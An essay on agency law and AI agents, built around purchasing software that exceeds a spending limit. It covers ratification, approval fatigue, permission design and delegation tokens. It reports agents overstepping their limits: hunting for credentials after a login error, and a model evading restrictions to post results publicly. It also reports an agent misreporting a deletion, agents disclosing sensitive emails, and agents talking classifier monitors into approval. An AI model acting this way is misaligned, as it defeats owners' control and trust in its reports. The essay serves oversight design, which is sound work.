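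When a legal agent uses the software, the ordinary rules apply. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, describes a fictional literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books. The author's agent is the company, not its software. If the software accepts a publishing offer that the author had reserved for her own decision, LitAI has exceeded its authority and she can ratify the deal.

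The same is true of employees. Suppose the manufacturer's human buyer may spend only $5,000 but sets up the purchasing software with a limit of $10,000. The software follows her instructions, so the overreach is hers, and the manager can ratify or refuse the order like any other she places. The company that made the software cannot ratify the order for the manufacturer, however much control it has over the model, because it was not buying the parts.

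### Logs that nobody reads

AI agents often leave detailed records that nobody opens. Suppose the $6,200 order appears on line 31,407 of the week's log on the manufacturer's server. Storing the log does not give the manufacturer the knowledge that ratification requires, because no employee whose knowledge counts as the company's has read it. Having a second program scan the log does not change this unless the program alerts somebody.

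The manufacturer may have decided in advance that nobody would check routine orders. That is a good reason to hold it to those orders, since people who automate their purchasing accept that some mistakes will get through. But the decision isn't ratification, because ratification comes after the act, and a manager who has never heard of an order has not chosen to accept it without knowing the facts.

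Her position is much worse if she has received a warning. Suppose the software emails her every Friday that some orders exceeded the limit, and she deletes the emails and lets the production line use the parts. A jury could infer that she chose not to learn the details. The Ninth Circuit thought a jury could draw that inference in *Henderson*, the student loan case. But the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, read literally, would still make ratification hard to prove.

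A supplier might compare the log to a company's books, which courts presume directors have read, at least when outsiders need protection. The comparison is fair if the log is a plain list of purchases that the manager is supposed to check every week, but poor if it is thousands of lines of technical data. Cheong and colleagues point out that the records AI systems now keep are designed for debugging, not for working out who caused what.

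Even a manager who reads the AI agent's own report may not know the material facts. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from one file but they remained in the current session. Purchasing software could misreport a price in the same way, so the manager should check the supplier's invoice before approving an order.

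### Benefits that arrive automatically

Software can deliver benefits before anyone has had a chance to decline them, so keeping them may not show assent. Suppose the AI agent signs the manufacturer up for a supplier's annual discount plan without permission. The plan costs $6,200 and pays a $600 rebate into the manufacturer's bank account every month. Keeping the first few rebates doesn't show that the manufacturer wanted the plan, because nobody there has heard of it.

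That changes when the manager learns of the terms. If she could cancel the plan but lets the rebates continue, each rebate is better evidence that she has accepted the plan. If she wants to refuse the plan but cannot stop the payments at once, she should tell the supplier so and keep the money separate until she can return it.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business whose chatbot gave a customer an invalid discount code. The business refunded the deposit, canceled the order and explained the error. The refund was consistent with rejecting the discount, but it would not have released the business if the chatbot's offer was already binding.

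The right to undo an error under section 10 is easier to lose. Someone who has "used or received any benefit or value" from what the other side sent may lose it, even if she never chose to receive the benefit. She would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

### Permission that belongs to someone else

A user can accept what an AI agent did on her behalf, but she cannot give permission that only someone else can give. This limit matters when an agent shops on another company's website. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute on unauthorized access to computers.

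In March, a district court barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems, even though users had let its assistant into their accounts (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on August 4. It concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of the statute (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon's site, even though the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site (passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

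The judges noted "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents and limited their decision to access under this statute and its California counterpart. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10.

The ruling is better for Perplexity than for its users, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. If a user says afterwards that she is happy with the purchase, that does not give her Amazon's consent, and its only effect may be to make it harder for her to deny that the visit was hers.

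An essay in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that courts should presume that an AI agent carrying out a user's task has that user's rights of access, but only for the task and what is necessary or incidental to it. If a user asks for a pair of shoes and the software also copies thousands of product reviews, her later approval might settle any complaint she had against the software's maker. It could not give her a right to copy the reviews if the site had never allowed it.

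The same limit protects people whose information an AI agent handles. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the agents' owner called a request urgent. The owner could ratify the disclosure, but could not waive the rights of the people named in the emails.

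## What tolerance of an AI agent's overreach shows

If a manager keeps paying for orders over a human buyer's limit, the buyer may eventually have good reason to think the limit no longer applies, and the law can then treat her as authorized. Software cannot gain legal authority this way. But when the factory next needs $6,300 of parts, the purchasing software will either order them or not, so someone has to decide how much past tolerance should count.

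Suppose the manufacturer's owner supervises the software herself and told it never to spend more than $5,000 on an order. It has since placed six orders, each for between $5,800 and $6,500. She paid for all of them and said nothing. The software could treat her silence as permission and place the seventh order, keep to $5,000 until she expressly raises the limit, or ask her whether she wants to raise it.

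### Treating silence as permission

People often infer permission from silence, and work would be slow if they didn't. If a boss hasn't complained about twelve slightly over-budget hotel bookings, her assistant would annoy her by asking about the thirteenth. By this argument, software that ignores its user's past behavior discards useful information about what the user wants.

Constant questions also defeat the purpose of delegating. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledged that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated check approve actions for them produce about 25% more proposed code changes, although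 these customers may have been more productive anyway.

Most mistakes may also be easy to fix. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by AI agents and estimated that only 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own AI model, Claude, classified the actions without seeing what customers' other systems did with them.

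The same study argues that making people approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That supports asking users for approval less often, but not treating their silence as permission. Anthropic wants users to be able to intervene when it matters, but a user who could have intervened may not have noticed what the agent did. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should likewise fill in details that a user left out, but that does not extend to overriding a stated $5,000 limit.

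### Requiring an express grant

The opposite view is that tolerance should give an AI agent no permission. Silence takes no effort, and an owner may be silent because she agrees, is busy or never opened the invoice. An agent that wrongly treats silence as permission could also do more damage than a human buyer who makes the same mistake. Desai and Riedl note that the speed of AI agents may lead them to make more and costlier mistakes than people. If thousands of companies use the same purchasing software, it may also misread silence in the same way at all of them.

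OpenAI takes this view in its *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which requires the AI and its user to share a clear understanding of what the AI may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest, the AI must keep to that scope "unless explicitly updated and approved by the original user or developer." OpenAI also wants software to record the scope in a form that other programs can enforce, with a maximum cost and a time after which the AI must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Under these rules, the owner's six payments would leave the limit at $5,000.

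Past conduct can still help the AI interpret an unclear instruction such as "about $5,000", because OpenAI tells its models to consider context and the user's history. Under Section 43, a single tolerated act can similarly help clarify an unclear instruction.

Anthropic applies a similar rule through a second AI model, a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier works on the principle that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. (Branches are separate lines of work on the same code.)

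The classifier does not apply this rule reliably. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized, and it let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. Sometimes it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, and Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern." Unlike OpenAI's rule, that comment leaves open whether ten approvals would be a pattern.

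Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, warns that "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals." OpenAI acknowledges the same about its own models. An owner who relies on a published rule about scope therefore still needs a way to check whether the software followed it.

An express-grant rule can keep a limit in force after everyone has stopped caring about it. If the owner doesn't mind $6,300 orders, software that stays within a $5,000 limit without telling anyone will leave the factory short of parts for no reason.

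### Asking for a standing permission

The software can avoid that by treating the six payments as a reason to ask. OpenAI requires its models to notify the user and seek approval if they cannot finish a task within the agreed scope, or if a broader scope would substantially improve the results. Applying this to tolerated overreach is an extension of the rule, but a natural one, because six orders above $5,000 suggest that the limit no longer suits the factory. The software might write:

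> I have placed six orders above your $5,000 limit since May, the largest for $6,500. You told me never to do this. Should I keep to $5,000 from now on, or may I order up to $6,500 of production parts at a time without asking?

This gives the owner the material facts and an easy way to say no. It also replaces many small interruptions with a single question. Desai and Riedl favor explanations that reach users before an AI agent acts, so that users can prevent a mistake rather than only reverse it.

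The approach has two weaknesses. First, the software may not ask. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that recognized it should consult its owner before carrying out someone else's request involving the owner's files, but carried it out without asking. Second, the owner may say yes without reading the question. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, this could train them to confirm everything.

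### What approval rates cannot show

Under the legal rule, tolerance counts only if the principal knew of the act and could have objected. A permission prompt seems to meet both conditions, since it shows the user the action and a button to refuse it. Users should therefore be especially likely to notice what they are approving. If they still approve actions without reading them, an owner's silence about an order she was never shown must be even weaker evidence that she accepted it.

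Users approve nearly all of these prompts. Anthropic put the figure at 93% in its engineering account of auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic thinks many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot prove that. Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks for something the user doesn't want. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only the unwanted ones approves 99% of them, while a user who approves every prompt without reading it approves 100%. It would be hard to tell the two apart from these rates alone. The 39% is not conclusive either, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to have it revised.

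Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

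The experiment has limits. The testers had none of their own code or money at risk, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also designed the study and used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions is what one would expect if people tire of checking. The testers' lack of a personal stake doesn't easily explain the fall, because it was the same throughout.

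Given these figures, a run of approvals is much weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example of a manager who let half of all excessive invoices pass, the chance of six silent payments in a row was one in 64. If people instead miss 86.4% of the actions they would want to refuse, six approvals in a row would happen about 42% of the time (0.864⁶). At the rate for tired testers, it would be about 74% (0.95⁶). Both figures are calculated as if the approvals were independent, so the real chance is probably higher.

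Reading a command in a coding tool differs from reading an invoice, so these percentages don't apply directly to the factory. But they show why we can infer little from the number of approvals unless we know how often the same person would have noticed a problem.

### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt it more often. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%.

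Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped checking each step and instead watch for trouble. If so, their silence means somewhat more than a beginner's. But the figures have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool may have quit before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the later figures. And the tool asked about everything by default, so some of the increase may come from users discovering that they could change this.

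Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than overreach. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. So a user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied with the quality of the work and have no view on whether the agent stayed in scope.

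Turning on automatic approval, unlike staying silent, expressly authorizes the software to act without asking, but only for what the setting covers. An owner who lets her purchasing software place orders without confirmation has said she doesn't want to see each order, but she hasn't agreed to remove the $5,000 limit.

### An owner who reads one order in ten

Suppose the purchasing software exceeds its limit on 20 orders over several months, and the owner reads a random 10% of all orders. On average she will see two of those 20 orders. The chance that she sees none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

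In principle, the software can still infer something from her silence. If she would have objected to every excessive order she read, there was an 88% chance that she would have read at least one and complained. But she may not notice that an order is excessive when she reads it. If she notices only 13.6% of the excessive orders she reads, as the testers did with dangerous commands, there is a 76% chance that she notices none of the 20, even though she would have objected to all of them.

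The legal condition also requires more than a likelihood that the owner saw at least one excessive order. An owner who has read two excessive orders has acquiesced in two at most, whereas the human buyer's manager had read all six. If the owner reads 10% of the orders, the chance that she has seen six or more of the 20 is about 1%.

If she read 21% of all orders, the chance of missing all 20 orders above $5,000 would fall to about 1%. She would have far less to read if the payment system sent her every order above that amount. Her silence would then be stronger evidence that she accepted them, provided the messages did not become so frequent that she stopped opening them.

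### Hundreds of acts before anyone can object

An owner cannot tolerate an order until she knows about it, even if she reads everything she is sent. The human buyer's six orders came about three weeks apart, so her manager had time to object to each one before the next. Software can place 20 orders while the owner is at lunch. If they all appear in one report on Friday afternoon, she has had one opportunity to object, and her silence before Friday is not evidence that she tolerated any of them.

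A user can go a long time without an opportunity to object. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but that the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These longest turns have since become somewhat shorter. The software should therefore count the occasions on which its user could have objected, not its own actions.

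Automated review makes the user's silence still less informative. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a classifier to review actions by default, so users no longer see many of the actions they would once have had to approve. A user who agreed to let the classifier check for problems has not tolerated an excessive action that it missed.

### An agent that writes its own reports

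An owner often knows only what the software reports to her. If its weekly summary reads "12 routine parts orders, all delivered" and omits that four exceeded the limit, her satisfied reply is not acquiescence in the excess. Cheong and colleagues observe that users expect an AI agent to report honestly on what it has done, but argue that it lacks the insight into its own workings needed for proper disclosure. The summary could therefore mislead her even if nobody designed the software to deceive her.

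Anthropic dealt with a related problem by hiding the agent's messages from the classifier, which receives only what the user wrote and the actions the agent is trying to take. Anthropic explains that the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into approving an action, for example by claiming "the user implicitly approved it earlier." The purchasing software would make the same claim about the seventh order. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was also worse at catching overreach when it received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

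The same precaution makes sense for any record of what the owner has tolerated. Suppose the software writes in its memory, "Owner accepts orders up to $6,500." This is a guess based on her silence, but a month later it may look like one of her instructions. Her messages and the supplier's invoices are safer evidence.

Mistakes of this kind can spread when one AI agent gives work to another. Anthropic points out that the second agent receives the first one's instruction as though it came from the user, so the task looks authorized. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, while it is still possible to see whether the user asked for it.

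### Overreach first, forgiveness later

If silence counted as permission, software could get a higher limit more easily by exceeding the old one than by asking. The owner would see a request and might refuse it. When she reads only one order in ten, an excessive order would probably go unread and then count as one more that she let pass.

A human buyer faces the same temptation, but she could lose her job or have to pay for the loss. Cheong and colleagues note that liability cannot deter software. Whether software has anything like an incentive depends on how its developer trains it. If the developer rewards finished tasks and penalizes only the overreach that users complain about, the training will favor overreach that users don't notice.

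An agent can overstep its authority without scheming. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said that it was not seeing Claude pursue its own goals in practice. Its internal incidents involved an agent too eager to finish the user's task. In one, the agent hit a login error and began searching the system for other credentials without asking permission. An employee who liked the finished work and never learned how the agent got past the error could easily have encouraged it to do the same again.

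Requiring the owner to grant a higher limit expressly removes most of the software's reward for exceeding the old one, because excessive orders no longer raise the limit by themselves. Some reward remains if the software places six excessive orders and then requests a standing permission from an owner who approves nearly every request. The request should therefore describe the earlier orders as breaches, not as evidence of good service. Ideally, the software would have asked before placing the first one.

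### An express yes can be careless too

Many Claude Code users have given very broad permissions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through certain programming languages, such as Python, which in practice gives the agent nearly the same freedom. Some of them may have thought they were granting much narrower permission. Anthropic's software ignores these broad rules while the classifier is in use.

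A careless yes is in one way worse than silence, because it can authorize every future order. But an owner is more likely to read an unusual question about a $6,500 limit than her fiftieth request to approve a box of bolts. The rejection rate for plans somewhat supports this, though users may reject many plans only to improve them. The agent should ask such questions rarely, make them specific, and send them when the owner has time to answer.

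### The seventh order, placed by software

The six payments are not enough for the software to place the $6,300 order without asking. If the owner didn't read the invoices, she hasn't tolerated anything. If she did read them, she is evidently paying attention and could answer a short question with little effort. Inferring permission saves the most time when the owner is hard to reach, but her silence is then the weakest evidence of what she wants.

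The software should therefore ask her, and keep to the $5,000 limit until she answers. If she approves orders of up to $6,500 for production parts, it can place this one. If she doesn't reply, it should not treat her silence as approval, but it can order the most urgent parts within the limit and leave the rest.

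## Deciding whether to widen an AI agent's standing permissions

When the purchasing software asks the manufacturer's owner to raise its $5,000 limit, she should first settle the status of the earlier orders, then judge the higher limit on its merits. Having let those orders pass is a good reason to ask whether $5,000 still suits the factory, but it is very weak evidence that a $6,500 limit would be safe.

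### List the orders and settle them

The software mentioned six orders in its request. Suppose the owner goes through the suppliers' invoices and finds twenty orders of between $5,100 and $6,500. She should build her list from invoices and bank records, because the software has already left out fourteen orders.

Next she should mark which orders she saw and understood at the time. Suppose she noticed the amount on five, opened the invoices for four more without looking at the total, and never saw the remaining eleven. Then she tolerated at most five. She also missed three-quarters of the breaches, which she should consider before relying on herself to catch the next one.

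Then she decides about each order separately. The factory has used and paid for the parts from eighteen of them, so she has little left to decide about those. The parts from the last two are still in their crates. If the supplier knew about the limit, she can accept one order and refuse the other. Neither decision changes what the software may do next week.

If she ever told her suppliers about the limit, she should also write to them now, because her payments may have led them to think it has lapsed.

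### Was the limit wrong or merely ignored?

A limit can go out of date. If the usual order of bearings cost $4,600 when the owner set the limit at $5,000, and the same order now costs $5,900, she probably meant the software to be able to buy it. But if the software went over the limit by combining two weeks' orders to get a discount, the limit applied as intended and the software disregarded it. If she likes the discount, she can allow combined orders for those parts without raising the limit on everything else.

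The software may also have lost the instruction that set the limit. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's classifier blocks actions a user has ruled out in conversation, but that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Raising the limit would not fix that, because the software could lose a $6,500 limit just as easily. The owner should set the limit in the payment system instead.

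OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users of its programming agent Codex, recommends correcting the boundary if too many ordinary actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer "to approve noisy escalations forever". The owner has been doing roughly the latter with her invoices.

### What the software should do in the meantime

Until the owner answers, the software should keep to the $5,000 limit, report every order that exceeded it, and propose a change it can justify. It should not split a $6,300 order into two orders of $3,150. When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, the agent is told not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Anthropic's classifier similarly keeps a user's stated limit in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if Claude judges that a condition for lifting it has been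 met.

The software should ask for the smallest change that would solve the problem. If all twenty orders were for bearings, it has no reason to ask for a higher limit on motors.

Claude Code has a sensible rule for when the user doesn't respond to a request to approve certain dangerous deletions, such as a command to erase their home folder. In auto mode, the terminal prompt shows a two-minute countdown, and if the user does nothing, the software refuses the command and carries on with other work. Section 177 of the German Civil Code also treats silence as refusal.

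### Twenty orders without a fault

The owner can want larger orders and still be wrong to allow them, because her consent doesn't affect how often the software makes mistakes. Suppose she now checks all twenty orders carefully and finds the right parts at fair prices, with no duplicates. That is encouraging, but twenty orders is a small sample for judging the software's error rate.

If each order has a chance *p* of being faulty, the chance of twenty sound orders in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the owner can therefore rule out a fault rate above 14%, but not one of 10%, which would still produce twenty sound orders about 12% of the time. If she had checked only the six orders that the software reported, she could not rule out a fault rate of 39%. She would need about 300 sound orders to rule out a fault rate above 1%.

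The calculation is also valid only if the orders are independent and alike. If all twenty went to one supplier with a stable price list, they provide little evidence about orders from other suppliers. A software update may make the old record irrelevant. If the owner's check catches only half of all faults, the upper limit doubles to about 28%.

She then needs to know how much money is at stake. If the software places 40 orders a month, raising the limit from $5,000 to $6,500 lets it commit up to $60,000 more each month without asking (40 × $1,500). The expected loss is lower, since most orders will be below the limit and nearly all the parts will be useful. But the software could exceed the $60,000 by placing more orders, say 80, because the limit applies only to the size of each order.

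A monthly cap solves both problems. If the factory needs about eight larger orders a month, the owner can allow eight, which cuts the extra exposure to $12,000. At the highest fault rate consistent with her record, about one of the eight would be faulty each month.

Alternatively, the software could ask her about each larger order, which means about two questions a week. I think an owner who is usually at her desk should answer them, at least for a few more months. A standing permission makes more sense if she travels often and the production line would stop until she answered.

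### Write the new permission

Suppose she decides to allow the larger orders. She should specify what the software may do, which parts and suppliers the permission covers, how much it may spend and for how long:

> Starting December 1, the purchasing software may order production parts from our two regular suppliers for up to $6,500 per order, including tax and delivery. It may place no more than eight orders above $5,000 in a calendar month. Orders to the same supplier on the same day count as one order. The limit for everything else is still $5,000. I approved this on November 24 after checking twenty earlier orders. This permission ends on February 28 unless I renew it in writing, and I can end it sooner by changing the limit in the payment system.

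A record of who approved the change matters when somebody later finds a $6,400 order and wonders whether anyone allowed it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a Codex log that shows whether each approval came from the user or from the configuration. The owner needs that distinction, but Codex exports the log only if somebody turns it on.

She can use better evidence at the review date. If the software places 24 more large orders by the end of February, and she checks them all and finds no fault, she will have 44 sound orders, and the highest fault rate she cannot rule out will be about 7%. If she hasn't checked them, the permission should lapse.

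The factory owner also needs to be able to revoke the permission immediately. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 paper on letting AI agents act through people's online accounts, argues that revocation should cancel active credentials and stop pending automated actions, and that without effective revocation, delegation begins to resemble handing over the account. If the owner lowers the factory agent's limit at eleven, an order scheduled for midnight should not go out.

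### How products store a yes

Makers of programming agents have had to decide what a user's approval covers, and they document the choices in detail. Four kinds of permission are common:

| Kind | Example | What happens next time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | "Yes" in Claude Code | The software asks again |
| Session | Approval of a tool in GitHub's Copilot CLI | The agent may use that tool until the session ends |
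| Saved rule | "Always Allow" in Microsoft's VS Code | The agent may run matching commands in later sessions |
| Automatic review | Auto-review in Codex | A second AI model judges the new request |

Users can't always tell from a button's label how long an approval lasts. Claude Code saves some "don't ask again" approvals for future sessions in the same project, but an approval to edit files expires when the session ends. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that "Always Allow" stays in effect after a restart. Both products let users list and remove saved approvals. In Claude Code, a change takes effect from the agent's next action, even mid-task.

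An approval that a user types in conversation is narrower. Claude Code's classifier normally treats it as covering one action unless the user clearly makes it a standing permission. The user must also name what makes the action dangerous. "You can force-push" does not authorize any force-push, because it does not identify the branch whose history the agent would overwrite.

Automatic review fits the series less well. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. A user's override of a refusal covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse it again.

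### When "always allow" allows too much

The most serious problem with saved approvals is that they can cover far more than the user saw. In Copilot CLI, for example, the agent might ask to run `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file. GitHub warns that if the user approves the tool for the rest of the session, the agent can run any `rm` command without asking, including `rm -rf ./*`, which can delete nearly everything in the current folder.

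The purchasing equivalent would be an "always allow orders" button beneath a $40 order for gloves. An owner who clicks it has seen only one order but has given the software permission to place any order.

Makers can help users avoid approving more than they intend. VS Code can offer to save approval for the exact command or for any command with the same opening words, and approval to read one website does not cover its subdomains. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow. The wording of a rule still matters. A rule for `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` also lets it change that history and publish the result.

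Users also write broad rules themselves, and not only in Claude Code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One had set a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks. These users worked at an AI company, so lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with constant requests for approval.

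A rule is still better than an instruction in one respect, because Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, whereas instructions only influence what the model tries to do, according to Anthropic. But a rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same command written another way. Similarly, if the owner's limit applies only to the order form, the software can get around it by ordering by email. She should apply the limit to the company's outgoing payments, so that it covers both kinds of order.

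### Letting the supplier check the limit

The supplier cannot see any of these settings. Under authenticated delegation, it could check the limit itself before accepting an order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* builds on OAuth 2.0, the system that lets a calendar service read someone's flight bookings without her airline password. The user registers her agent with an identity provider and signs a digital credential called a delegation token. The token refers to her identity and the agent's, and can specify what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has revoked it.

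The supplier's system could then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for this manufacturer, and that the agent may order parts for up to $6,500 until February 28. If disputes over AI agents follow the rules on apparent authority, the token would also have the same effect as sending the supplier a copy of the limit.

The terms have to be precise enough for a computer to check. The same paper argues that ordinary language is too ambiguous to be the only control, and suggests that an AI model translate the user's instructions into formal rules for her to approve. "Routine parts" might become a list of 300 part numbers. Her signature proves that she approved the list, but not that she read it.

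A token with a limit per order can also let the software exceed its monthly budget. Suppose the software has $6,000 left and sends a $5,000 order to each of two suppliers in the same second. Each supplier sees a valid token and an order within the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a central record that sets aside the money for each order before issuing a credential for that order alone, so the second order would fail. Google's payment protocol for AI agents addresses a different risk by tying the user's signed authorization to the contents of a particular transaction.

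Software often passes work to other software, and the limits on the first need to apply to the second. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it delegates. It also describes a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. This is convenient when two departments use the same agent. But if the owner and the factory manager have each authorized the purchasing software, it could keep ordering under the manager's permission after the owner revokes hers.

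### How OpenAI restored access after overreach

OpenAI faced a more serious version of the owner's problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), the model also got around restrictions that blocked its goal. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on told participants to post theirs on a public website, and the model got past the restrictions and did so.

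OpenAI stopped internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause it. OpenAI had found that each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. At the factory, for example, the agent could place ten orders of $4,900 in one afternoon.

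Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is OpenAI's own assessment, with no detection rates and a short period of observation, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI's response is still a good model for the owner. It restricted access, fixed what it could, and tested the changes before letting people use the model again. It did not treat the value of the model's work as a reason to relax the limits the model had broken. The owner can do much the same by having the payment system reject every payment above $5,000 while she checks the twenty orders.

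### Acts that need an express yes

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes granting standing permissions by default for routine tasks that are low in stakes and easy to reverse, and granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task. It would also let an agent qualify for standing permissions through a good enough reputation score. That is reasonable if the score is based on work that somebody checked, but if it only counts orders that drew no complaint, relying on it would mean treating silence as permission.

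For some acts, an owner's repeated tolerance alone should never widen the agent's authority. *Delegation Rights* would require extra confirmation for acts such as irreversible payments, changes to security settings, deletion of important data, messages that materially affect other people, and "legally binding submissions". Read literally, the last category would cover every parts order, because a purchase order is meant to bind. An owner should be able to waive the extra confirmation for a defined class of routine orders, but only expressly.

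Irreversible acts belong on the list mainly because the harm from misreading the owner's silence can't be undone. If the software wrongly takes her silence as approval to order returnable parts, she can send them back. But when OpenAI closed its model's public submission, even though it acted quickly, other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Another common argument is that silence about an irreversible act reveals little about what the owner wants. If the software emails a customer an unauthorized offer, for example, she may say nothing because the email can't be taken back. That argument is incomplete, because she could still object to prevent the next email, so her silence over a long run of them might eventually show that she didn't mind.

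The rule only stops the software from inferring permission from the owner's failure to complain. She can still approve routine emails to suppliers in a single sentence. This answers the usual objection that many irreversible acts are trivial, and that asking about every routine email would make the software useless.

Acts that affect other people's rights are simpler, because even the owner's express permission cannot replace theirs.

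The agent's own permissions need the strictest protection. When an owner tolerates an order over the limit, there is still evidence of the breach. But if the agent raises its limit in the payment system from $5,000 to $10,000 and nobody notices, every later order up to $10,000 will appear to be within the limit. The owner will receive no warnings about those orders and so won't know to object.

Programming agents already have some protection of this kind. By default, Codex makes the project folder that holds its configuration read-only. In Claude Code, a saved rule that lets the agent edit files does not pre-approve changes to the agent's own settings, although a user can expressly allow some of those changes for one session. The classifier also blocks the agent from altering its session transcripts. The owner should protect her purchasing records in the same way, since she will need them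 when she reviews the new limit in February.
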